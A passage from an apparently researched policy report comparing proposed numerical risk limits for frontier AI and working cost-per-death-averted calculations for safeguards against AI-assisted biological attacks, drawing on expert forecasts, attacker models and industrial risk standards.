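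IAPS took its figures from a survey of societal-risk limits in other industries. The maximum frequency allowed for events that kill 1,000 or more people ranged from once in 10,000 years to once in 10 billion years. The broadly acceptable frequency was generally a hundred times lower. IAPS tentatively suggested the maximum range for Anthropic's level 4 and the broadly acceptable range for level 3. It thought that Anthropic's thresholds probably allowed more risk. IAPS did not use the cost of making AI safer to set these figures.

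Koessler and colleagues cite a Sandia National Laboratories survey with a similar spread. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the annual probability that regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The table shows the regulators at each end and HSE's line for a chemical site.

| Where the limit applies | Unacceptable above (per year) | Acceptable below (per year) |
|---|---|---|
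| British transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| British chemical site (HSE's line) | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 10 million |
| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 billion |
| Frontier AI, as suggested by IAPS | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion | 1 in a million to 1 in a trillion |

The choice of industry affects the justified spending far more than any choice of price. At UKOPA's ceiling of £25 million per death averted, removing the whole risk of a 1,000-death accident would justify spending £25,000 a year at the British transport level of 1 in a million, and 25 pence a year at the Swiss level of 1 in 100 billion.

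The proposed limits may vary partly because they cover different things. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit should be stricter if it covers fewer kinds of accident. American regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total about the same.

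A regulator of AI would also have to choose whether the limit applies to each model or to all models together. If each model were allowed a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and 50 models were in use, the total chance would be about 1 in 200 a year. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) points out that society accepts the risk from all companies together, while most discussion concerns the procedures of individual companies.

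A risk limit also depends on the period over which risk is measured. Aviation limits apply per flight-hour and nuclear limits per reactor-year. Koessler and colleagues think 12 months might suit AI companies, but an attacker may need several years to develop a biological weapon, and a limit covering only harm within a year would exclude the attack.

### A limit that informs the decision

Koessler and colleagues don't choose a number from this range. They want companies to set a risk threshold, use it to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. The method has three steps:

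1. Set the limit. For example, a model may add no more than a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people.

2. Model the route to harm. If analysts expect 20 groups a year to attempt such an attack with the model's help, the model may add at most 1 in 200,000 to each group's chance of success.

3. Find the capability that would break the limit. Analysts look for the level of skill at which a model would give that much help, and the company adds safeguards before a model reaches it.

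The main advantage of a risk threshold is that it directly concerns harm to society, while a capability threshold could restrict a harmless skill or miss a dangerous one. A company could also measure the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in one unit, such as expected deaths, and spend its safety budget consistently. ICI wanted a standard price per life for the same reason. Koessler and colleagues admit that risk estimates would allow this consistency even without a limit. But a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. It also leaves the company free to find cheaper or better safeguards.

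Nobody can yet reliably estimate the risks from frontier AI. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence on who might attack and how. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. A company that crossed a threshold might have to tell its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

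They would also let a company keep a capability threshold that looks too lax by its own estimates, if the model's benefits are large or the estimates seem unreliable. This exception is sensible while the estimates are poor, but it is a large loophole because a company could give one of those reasons almost every time.

Another objection is that a general-purpose model resembles electricity, and its maker can't foresee or answer for everything people do with it. Koessler and colleagues reply that the law already limits which consequences a person must answer for, and a regulator could set similar limits for AI developers. They think a risk limit is most justified where one event could cause great harm and no downstream company could be held responsible.

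### Benefit, cost and uncertainty

Whoever sets the limit has to make three trade-offs, the first of which is between harm and benefit. Koessler and colleagues would allow a higher limit for an activity with greater benefits, as the shipping method does by using revenue. They distinguish setting a limit from applying it. HSE's rule that benefits can't excuse an intolerable risk is about applying the limit, which should already reflect the benefits.

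The second trade-off is the cost of safeguards, and Koessler and colleagues describe two ways to handle it. A regulator could raise the risk limit when safeguards are expensive, or fix an upper limit regardless of cost and apply the ALARP test below it. The fixed limit is better, because the other approach would allow the most risk to the company whose model is hardest to make safe.

The third is how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain. A strict limit will sometimes block a safe model, and a loose one will sometimes let a dangerous model through. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for harm that is severe or irreversible. The Dutch nuclear industry goes further and requires an accident ten times as deadly to be a hundred times as rare. It allows an accident that kills 1,000 people once in a billion years. The same rule would allow one that kills a million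 people once in a million billion years, a rate no one could hope to verify for an AI model.

### Other ways to set the number

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, wants the limit stated as a figure for probability multiplied by severity over a period of time. If severity is hard to measure, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) allows a described scenario with a probability attached. It gives, only as an illustration, a chance of no more than 10 per cent a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. How strict such a limit is depends heavily on the scenario, since this damage could mean a brief power cut or thousands of deaths.

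Their framework links the limit to how capable the model is and how well its safeguards work, both of which a company can measure. Any two of the three determine the third. If the limit is a 1 per cent chance of harm and a model without safeguards would create a 10 per cent chance, the safeguards must cut the risk by at least 90 per cent. Cost has a small role. A developer that departs from the norms of other industries has to justify doing so, and a detailed cost-benefit analysis is one way to do that.

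In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, written for a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) are less confident that a single figure is possible. They warn that estimates for rare or new catastrophes may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line. They still want companies to estimate likelihood and severity, and they aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety, but they give no definitive likelihoods of their own. The paper also covers discrimination and misinformation, which would be hard to express in expected deaths.

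The best evidence of wider expert opinion is *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), by the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and Oxford researchers. They invited 379 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and 166 took part. The table gives the average ratings most relevant to a numerical limit.

| Statement | Average rating |
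|---|---|
| Companies may downplay risks to stay within a threshold | 1.44 |
| There should be a level above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| Panels of different stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Between the upper and lower levels, companies should add safeguards unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | 0.90 |
| Thresholds should be at least partly numerical | 0.62 |
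| Cost-benefit analysis should help to set risk thresholds | 0.59 |
| A model that exceeds a risk threshold may not be deployed | 0.00 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts therefore leaned towards something like HSE's three bands, with the cost test in the middle one. But they were evenly balanced on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a model, mainly because they distrusted the estimates. HSE's upper boundary is much weaker without such a rule. Respondents from the private sector were less supportive of deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, averaging −0.08, compared with 0.70 for everyone else.

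Schuett and colleagues note that the survey may have implied that thresholds are desirable, because it never asked whether they are. Schuett also co-wrote the paper by Koessler and colleagues, and he, Campos and Papadatos contributed to *Risk Tiers*. The agreement between these proposals is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between the same number of independent proposals would be.

### Where the cost of a safeguard enters

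*Risk Tiers*, which came out of a meeting of experts at Oxford, comes closest of these proposals to calculating the cost per death averted. Caputo and colleagues would sort models into tiers by the chance of a given amount of harm, measured in lives, money or something else. Under their "risk budget", a company would estimate how much each safeguard costs and how much it reduces the risk. They give the hypothetical example of a technique that costs $500,000 and makes it 10 per cent harder to get dangerous help from a model.

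If that technique also cut expected deaths by 10 per cent, from 1 a year to 0.9, and the $500,000 were a yearly cost, its ICAF would be $5 million. For a model expected to cause 0.01 deaths a year, the same percentage cut would have an ICAF of $500 million. A British operator could refuse the technique in the second case. Under the risk budget, a company would still have to reach the acceptable tier and could consider cost only when choosing how to get there.

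Caputo and colleagues also consider a stricter alternative, in which a regulator requires certain safeguards whatever they cost. They suggest this for safeguards against the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It might also suit a regulator that doesn't trust companies to balance cost against risk. Caputo and colleagues would also like to count the benefits of AI, but doubt that anyone can yet predict how much a particular model will help to cure cancer, or compare that with deaths from an attack.

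*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) would let AI developers rely on the British idea of gross disproportion, but also notes that even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would make the severity appear infinite. These two ideas conflict because no finite cost could be disproportionate to an infinite harm.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) raises a more basic objection, calling cost-benefit analysis "poorly suited" to safety decisions with high uncertainty. Such analysis also works badly for harms that nobody can quantify. One alternative the paper mentions, which planners use for climate risks, is to test each option against many plausible futures and look for an option that works tolerably well in most of them. This avoids relying on one probability, but someone still has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include.

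They also doubt that a company can simply add up different risks. In other industries, a greater reduction in one risk can sometimes make up for an increase in another. It is unclear whether a model that makes cyberattacks less likely should be allowed to make biological attacks more likely, or whether one unacceptable risk should be enough to block it.

The most recent proposal, from July 2026, tries to use a common unit. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, want a minimum standard for all companies, because a company with weak thresholds puts pressure on its competitors to match them. For deliberate misuse, they calculate:

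Expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The added harm is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it, summed over all the ways to attack. For example, 1,000 attempts a year with a 2 per cent success rate and $10 million of harm per success would cause $200 million of harm a year. If a model raised the attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3 per cent, the harm would rise to $450 million, an increase of $250 million. Anterola and colleagues then adjust for how the company releases the model, since anyone can remove the safeguards from a model with freely available weights.

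They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that increased that cost by 1 per cent might therefore add between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. They describe their other inputs as illustrative, and find the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any estimate.

Their benchmarks draw on the Californian and New York laws and on the US Department of Transportation, whose VPF could help put deaths and damage in the same unit. But the formula has no term for the cost of a safeguard, so it can't produce an ICAF.

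The proposals differ as follows.

| Proposal | Form of the limit | Who should set it | Role of safeguard costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | Yearly frequency of events with 1,000 or more deaths | Eventually a government or industry body | None in the figures |
| Koessler and colleagues | Likelihood and severity | Ideally regulators | Can raise the limit, or apply only below it |
| Campos and colleagues | Probability and severity per unit of time | Regulators, through a democratic process | Can help to justify a departure from other industries' norms |
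| Raman and colleagues | Likelihood matched to severity, without fixed figures | Many groups together | Not among the main considerations |
| Schuett and colleagues' respondents | Mild support for numbers | Panels of stakeholders | ALARP test in the middle band |
| Caputo and colleagues | Chance of a given harm, where measurable | The public and governments | Guides the choice of safeguard, unless a regulator requires one |
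| Ziosi and colleagues | Criteria tied to harm, with no figure proposed | No single body named | Doubtful about cost-benefit analysis |
| Anterola and colleagues | Expected harm per year for misuse | A common minimum that companies may exceed | None in the formula |

### The case against a number

A company that must stay below a limit has a reason to produce a low risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, so that none of them can aim for a particular total. This would make deliberate manipulation harder, but small errors in the same direction would still compound. If the estimate multiplies five probabilities and each is half what it should be, the result is 32 times too low.

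*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority first set an acceptable probability of failure for an AI system and the conditions in which it applies. A statistical test would then vary the system's inputs at random to estimate how often it fails. On small neural networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, the estimates were within 1 per cent of exact calculations. The test covers a system's own errors and excludes deliberate attacks, so although it could help to certify an automatic brake, it can't measure how likely somebody is to use a chatbot to start a pandemic.

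Even a perfect estimate wouldn't settle how much risk is acceptable, because that depends on how much people value a life, what they owe to future generations and how cautious they want to be. Citizens disagree about all of these. Caputo and colleagues argue that the public and governments should decide, and that companies shouldn't dictate how much risk everyone else must bear.

Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already choose how much risk to accept. A company that releases a model might be accepting a 0.01 per cent increase in the chance that somebody acquires a biological weapon, whether or not it has calculated the figure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's framework 0 per cent for stating its risk tolerance fully in numbers, but OpenAI still has to decide which models to release. This is a good answer to the complaint that a limit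 would be political, because companies make the choice even if they don't state it, but it is a much weaker answer to the problem of measurement. A company could publish a strict limit and a risk estimate that conveniently falls below it, and look safer than a company that admitted it didn't know its risk.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI developers have borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from safety engineering without the publicly agreed risk tolerances that gave those terms their meaning. Their paper for the AI Now Institute, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, is mainly about military uses of AI. They cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought that in a democracy a technologist's role ends with measuring the risk.

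Most of the proposals would also give a public body the final say, but IAPS, Koessler and colleagues, and Campos and colleagues would all let companies set their own limits until regulators do. Khlaaf and Myers West's objection applies to that interim arrangement, which could last a long time. The best defence of the arrangement is that outsiders can criticise a published limit more easily than a hidden one.

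Khlaaf and Myers West want AI to meet established standards, but Starr's figures for nuclear power show why a regulator couldn't simply copy those standards. He proposed an upper bound of 1 death a year per 10,000 people and a design target of 1 per 100 million. Applied to all 8 billion people on Earth, the upper bound would permit 800,000 deaths a year and the target would permit 80.

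## Calculating the cost per death averted for AI-assisted biological attacks

An analyst can come closer to completing an ICAF calculation for biological attacks than for any other catastrophic risk from AI. Forecasters have estimated the yearly chance of a deadly human-caused epidemic, how much capable AI models would raise it, and how much safeguards would then lower it. The rest of the calculation follows the same steps as for a pipeline.

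### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

The main forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a summary of a study released in July 2025. LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The institute questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

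They estimated the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then re-estimated it for 13 scenarios in which AI had gained some ability, and for cases in which companies and governments had also adopted safeguards.

| Scenario | Median expert's estimate of the yearly risk |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
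| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

Under the combined safeguards, developers keep the weights of frontier models private and protect the models against jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's restrictions. Major economies also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The institute says the superforecasters and experts gave similar answers about AI abilities.

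Most respondents expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model could already do so in April 2025. Taken literally, the 1.5 per cent forecast therefore applies now.

A laboratory study suggests a lower figure. In 2025 the non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete basic molecular biology tasks. Of those with internet access alone, 6.6 per cent completed all three core tasks, compared with 5.2 per cent of those who could also use AI models. The difference was not statistically significant. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the result. The median forecaster expected 27 per cent of the AI group to succeed.

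The same 77 people forecast the risk of a large outbreak in 2028. Their median was again 0.3 per cent, but a quarter of them gave 0.005 per cent or less and another quarter gave 1 per cent or more. When 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial's result, the median fell to 0.2 per cent.

AI had by then passed the virology test that experts in 2025 thought would signal a fivefold rise in risk, so they had probably read too much into that test. But the trial does not prove that AI is safe, because it used models from summer 2025 and newer ones are far more capable. Forecasters told Parry and colleagues that they would raise their estimate to 0.7 per cent if a later trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it.

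In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing forecasts made by AI models. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports four frontier models' median forecasts of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity. The medians were 0.01 per cent within 12 months, 0.47 per cent by the end of 2030 and 6 per cent by the end of 2050. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent, while human experts gave 2 per cent.

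Those figures cover every kind of AI catastrophe, not just epidemics. The outlook also tracks human-caused epidemics, but it counts $220 billion of damage as equivalent to 100,000 deaths, so its forecasts don't measure deaths alone. The best models now predict about as accurately as superforecasters on the institute's benchmark, which is some reason to take their forecasts seriously, though nobody can yet score a forecast for 2050.

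### From percentages to pounds

The like-for-like fall is from 1.25 per cent to 0.4 per cent, because the 1.5 per cent figure belongs to a different scenario.

1. Reduction in risk. 1.25 − 0.4 = 0.85 percentage points a year.

2. Deaths averted. 0.85 per cent of 100,000 is 850 a year. This is a minimum, because the question was about epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people.

3. Value. At UKOPA's VPF of £2.5 million, 850 deaths are worth about £2.1 billion a year.

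4. Ceiling. With a proportion factor of 10, the safeguards would have to cost more than about £21 billion a year before anyone could refuse them.

Starting from 1.5 per cent would give 1,100 deaths, £2.75 billion and £27.5 billion, which overstates the benefit by almost 30 per cent.

The analyst also needs the cost of the safeguards to calculate an ICAF. Each cost in this table is invented and covers the whole package of safeguards for a year.

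| Yearly cost of the safeguards | ICAF | Proportion factor |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million | £118,000 | 0.05 |
| £1 billion | £1.2 million | 0.5 |
| £10 billion | £11.8 million | 4.7 |
| £30 billion | £35.3 million | 14 |

Caputo and colleagues' hypothetical $500,000 technique, which makes dangerous help 10 per cent harder to get, would look cheap. In the influenza scenario, AI adds 0.95 percentage points to the baseline risk. If the technique removed a tenth of that increase at a cost of $500,000 a year, it would avert 95 deaths a year at about $5,300 each.

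But running a filter may be the smallest part of the total cost. Keeping weights private deprives people of the benefits of an open model, and a filter that blocks attackers will also block some legitimate biologists. The analyst should subtract the lives their work would have saved, as Cox did for divers killed while fitting a safety valve. If that work would have saved 100 lives a year, the package averts a net 750 deaths instead of 850.

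### Other forecasts and larger epidemics

The next table repeats the calculation with the lower quartile, median and upper quartile from Parry and colleagues' survey. It assumes that AI and the safeguards change each forecaster's baseline in the same proportions as they changed the median expert's in 2025. The larger death tolls are 2.5 million, an average used again below, and 20 million, roughly the excess deaths from COVID-19. Each cell shows the deaths averted per year and the most the safeguards could cost at £25 million per death averted.

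| Baseline forecast | 100,000 deaths | 2.5 million deaths | 20 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.005%) | 14; £350 million | 350; £8.9 billion | 2,800; £71 billion |
| Median (0.3%) | 850; £21 billion | 21,000; £530 billion | 170,000; £4.3 trillion |
| High (1%) | 2,800; £71 billion | 71,000; £1.8 trillion | 570,000; £14 trillion |

The ceiling varies by a factor of 40,000, even though the quartiles exclude half the forecasters. A package costing £5 billion a year would pass in eight of the nine cells and fail badly in the other, so at that price the decision varies less than the ceiling does. At £50 billion a year, the package would fail in three cells.

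The minimum toll of 100,000 probably leaves out most of the expected deaths. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the risk of engineered pathogens killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 0.8 per cent, and the median biorisk expert put it at 3 per cent, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) converts such long-range forecasts into yearly ones with a short formula:

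Yearly risk = 1 − (1 − total risk)^(1 ÷ number of years)

Spread over 78 years, the superforecasters' 0.8 per cent is about 0.01 per cent a year, and the experts' 3 per cent is about 0.04 per cent. With at least 800 million deaths in each case, the expected toll is 82,000 a year for the superforecasters and 310,000 for the experts. The baseline forecast of 0.3 per cent, at 100,000 deaths, gives 300 deaths a year. The comparison is loose because the tournament covered decades of future technology and attacks by governments as well as individuals, but it suggests that the £21 billion ceiling is much too low if the safeguards also work against the largest attacks.

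Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues estimate that respiratory pandemics kill 2.5 million people a year on average. The 170,000 deaths in the table are about 7 per cent of that. A government with £20 billion to spend might save more people by preparing for the next influenza pandemic, but that does not excuse a company whose product adds to the risk.

### Starting from the number of attackers

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) converts a model's test results all the way to dollars. The analysis covers only individuals and very small groups who release a virus. It multiplies the number of people with a given level of training by the share who could make a virus, the share who would not be stopped, the share who would try in a given year, the chance of an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

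Righetti then supposes that AI helps an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to succeed in the laboratory and also helps them to plan. The number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises less, from 0.15 to about 1 per cent, because most of the newly capable people are less likely to try than trained virologists. Expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Preventing the extra 12,000 deaths is worth about $100 billion a year at $8.75 million per death, or £30 billion at UKOPA's VPF.

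In Righetti's estimate, AI adds about 0.9 percentage points of risk, almost the same as in the institute's influenza scenario. The two estimates are not independent, because Righetti used the institute's survey as one of the inputs. Righetti's total is much larger because it uses an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, whereas the earlier calculation used the minimum of 100,000.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own figures. Their combined medians rose from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths a year. The six experts' medians alone rose from 5,000 to 7,000, an increase one sixth the size of Righetti's. All the ranges were very wide, and the 90 per cent interval for Righetti's 14,000 runs from 1,200 to 305,000.

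These headline figures are medians, but an ICAF calculation needs expected deaths, which are an average over all the possibilities, including the small chance that the risk is very high. If Righetti's estimates follow a lognormal distribution, a common skewed curve, the stated ranges imply averages of about 8,000 deaths a year without the AI help and 58,000 with it. Averting the additional 50,000 or so deaths a year would then be worth £125 billion, rather than the £30 billion implied by the medians. A company that used the medians could therefore undervalue a safeguard fourfold under the same assumptions.

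### How far the forecasts exceed HSE's line

If HSE's line is extended far beyond the accidents it was meant for, it allows one site to cause an accident with 100,000 deaths once in 10 million years.

| Forecast | Yearly risk | Multiple of HSE's line |
|---|---|---|
| Parry and colleagues, lower quartile | 0.005% | 500 |
| Parry and colleagues, median after the trial | 0.2% | 20,000 |
| Median expert in 2025, baseline | 0.3% | 30,000 |
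| Influenza scenario with safeguards | 0.4% | 40,000 |
| Influenza scenario without safeguards | 1.25% | 125,000 |

Since ICAF doesn't apply above the line, an operator would have to adopt the safeguards even if they cost £100 billion a year, and then stop if the remaining risk was still too high.

The comparison is unfair to AI because the forecasts cover the whole world and include epidemics that have nothing to do with AI. AI companies are responsible only for the increase over the baseline, which is 0.95 percentage points without safeguards and 0.1 with them. But even 0.1 points is 10,000 times what HSE allows a single chemical site. The loosest industrial limit that Koessler and colleagues list, for moving dangerous substances around Britain, would permit ten times as much as HSE's line if extended with the same slope, and 0.1 points would still be 1,000 times that limit.

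A limit that grows with the size of the industry is less strict. The shipping method would allow AI companies that together earn $500 billion a year to cause an epidemic with 100,000 deaths about once in 640 years, or a 0.16 per cent chance each year. The added risk would be six times this limit without safeguards and just below it with them. The shipping method's weaknesses also apply here.

The result is milder still when measured as individual risk. If an average epidemic kills 2.5 million people, an extra 0.95 percentage points of annual probability means about 24,000 expected deaths a year, or a yearly risk of 3 in a million for each person on Earth. That falls in HSE's middle band, where the test of cost per death averted applies. With safeguards, the added risk drops to about 0.3 in a million, which HSE would call broadly acceptable.

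A single-site limit is therefore too strict for a worldwide industry, and there is no agreed alternative. But the choice of unit does not explain the whole gap, because deployment without safeguards would exceed even the generous shipping limit at the median forecast.

### No tank to point to

All these calculations treat AI as a single source of danger, like a tank in a chemical plant. But a dangerous ability may exist in dozens of models at once, and in stolen or released copies of model weights, so withdrawing one model would not remove the ability from the others.

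The engineer can also calculate an accident frequency from the failure rates of valves and alarms, as Bulloch did at ICI. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain that modern AI doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates and can fail in ways its designers never considered. They propose that assessors place each risk in a broad band, such as an order of magnitude, instead of estimating an exact probability.

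Ranges are precise enough for some decisions. Suppose the yearly chance of an epidemic is between 0.1 and 1 per cent, and an epidemic would kill between 1 million and 10 million people. Expected deaths are then between 1,000 and 100,000 a year. A measure that removed the whole risk for £1 billion a year would cost between £10,000 and £1 million per death averted, so it would pass anywhere in that range. At £50 billion a year, the range would be £500,000 to £50 million, and the analyst would need better evidence to decide.

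To account for released weights, Anterola and colleagues multiply the expected harm by a number that depends on who has access to the model. The multiplier is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, less than 1 for access limited to vetted users, and possibly more than 1 for open weights. If a model added 100 expected deaths a year on the developer's servers and the multiplier for open weights were 3, keeping the weights private would avert 200 expected deaths a year.

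This sensibly treats a form of release, rather than a particular machine, as the source of risk. But they chose the multipliers by judgement, and say their evidence is weakest on this point. The formula also gives harm per year, but the release of weights is permanent, so an analyst should add up the harm for as long as people are likely to use the copies.

### Who is exposed and who would attack

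In a pandemic nearly everyone is exposed, so the main uncertainty is how many of them would die.

Natural epidemics provide some evidence. Most of the sources that Righetti compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the average to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. More than half of the original average therefore comes from these very rare disasters, so analysts should publish the result with and without them.

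The number of people who would try is much harder to estimate. Public records contain about eight American incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that the true rate of people intending to use it was above ten a year, more than 30 times higher. Police may keep a foiled plot quiet, and some plotters give up before anyone notices. Governments could narrow this gap using secret intelligence that an AI company doesn't have. The company could still calculate the ICAF for several rates of attempted attack and let officials judge which rate is most accurate.

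### Attackers who adapt

Unlike a corroded valve, a person blocked by a filter may well try something else. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) notes that Anthropic recently disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its Claude models for help enhancing pathogens or toxins.

Suppose a filter stops 95 per cent of dangerous requests, but half of the people it stops get the same help from another company's model. The filter then prevents only 47.5 per cent of the harm, and its ICAF doubles. To find the lower figure, a company has to pay skilled testers to get round the filter and to check what help they could get elsewhere. It has to repeat these tests whenever a rival releases a new model.

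People are also more likely to attempt an attack that has become easier, so an analyst who varies one factor at a time will miss most of the danger. In Righetti's model, raising science graduates' success rate in the laboratory to 10 per cent leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year if nothing else changes. Raising the share who attempt an attack to one in a million, again with nothing else changed, leaves them below 33,000. Doing both takes the total above 100,000.

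The same link can make a safeguard avert more deaths than its blocking rate suggests, because some people won't try at all if a filter makes success look unlikely. Righetti recommends linking the two factors in a formal model. Nobody has measured how strong the link is, so for now that model would mainly show how much the result depends on its strength.

### Added risk and a moving baseline

A filter can prevent only the harm that a model adds. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found the early research on that added harm immature and often speculative. Active Site's trial is much better evidence because it randomly assigned people to work with or without AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which reports the trial, estimates that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

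At the lower end of that interval, AI reduced a novice's chances of success, so a filter on those models would avert no deaths and its ICAF would be infinite. At the upper end, AI more than doubled those chances. A company could use the same trial to justify keeping the filter or dropping it, depending on which end it quoted.

Repeated trials would help, because forecasters have already said how they would interpret the results. If half of the novices succeeded, the median forecaster would put the yearly risk at 1.3 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent if only one in 20 did. The difference is at least 1,000 expected deaths a year for an outbreak that kills 100,000. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) makes this kind of link systematic:

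1. Analysts estimate the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI.

2. They choose indicators of what a model adds, such as its scores on particular tests.

3. Experts estimate how each score would change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage.

4. A computer draws thousands of combinations from the experts' ranges, which gives a distribution of the total risk instead of one figure.

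When a company releases a new model, analysts can enter its scores and rerun the simulation. The result is the total harm from AI compared with a world without AI. That comparison suits a tolerability limit, but an ICAF has to use today's world as its baseline, so analysts should state which baseline each figure uses.

### Dividing the risk among companies

Suppose three companies offer equally capable models, and filters on all three would avert 850 deaths a year. Each filter costs £200 million a year. An attacker needs only one unfiltered model, so a company that installs a filter alone averts no deaths, and under the usual test each company could refuse to install one. Yet the three filters together cost £600 million a year, or about £700,000 per death averted, which is well below the VPF.

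AI companies recognise the problem. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's description of safety as "a collective action problem" and Google DeepMind's statement that its framework will protect society effectively only if other organisations provide similar protection.

The Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing up a joint result, averages what each company adds over every possible order in which the companies could act. Here the first two filters add nothing and the third adds everything, so each company gets credit for averting a third of the 850 deaths. Each then has the same ICAF of £700,000, and none can justify refusing. If the companies differed in size, the shares would be unequal, and calculating them would require an estimate of what every combination of filters achieves.

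A regulator can avoid most of that work by calculating one ICAF for a rule that binds every company, but it would still have to decide how much of the reduction in risk is due to others. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments might each contribute to an attack. In the institute's survey, the fall to 0.4 per cent also depended on DNA companies screening their orders, so AI companies can't take credit for all of it.

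Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) say in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that it is still undecided who should model the risks and who should audit the results. They sketch an arrangement in which developers build the risk models, independent experts check them, and regulators compare the results with a limit set in advance. This would suit an industry-wide ICAF, provided developers had to use the same assumptions about attackers and about each other.

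### Safeguards with an uncertain effect

The fall from 1.25 to 0.4 per cent is the difference between two opinions about 2028, and nobody has measured it. If the safeguards reduced the risk only to 1.15 per cent, they would avert 100 deaths a year instead of 850, and their ICAF would be 8.5 times as high. The proportion factor for a £10 billion package would rise from 4.7 to 40.

Part of the answer is to work out where in an attack a safeguard acts. Anterola and colleagues set out the arithmetic for cyberattacks, and it holds for any plan with several stages. If an attacker must complete every stage, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each one, so a safeguard that halves any of them halves the total. Alternative routes are different:

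Chance that at least one route works = 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Here a and b are the chances of success by two independent routes. If each works half the time, an attacker who tries both succeeds 75 per cent of the time. A safeguard that halves the chance on one route lowers this only to 62.5 per cent, a cut of one sixth. An analyst who assumed it halved the overall risk would make it look three times as cost-effective as it is.

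Companies can measure some of these probabilities directly, such as how often a filter fails, but they can't measure how often a failure leads to an epidemic.

Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for events they consider unacceptable. They would like AI developers to prove mathematically that certain failures can't happen, but today's models are too opaque for that. Requiring DNA companies to screen every order is a more modest fixed requirement. It doesn't guarantee that an epidemic will be prevented, but inspectors can check whether a company has complied without having to agree on how many people want to start one.

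## How much to spend against a risk to everyone

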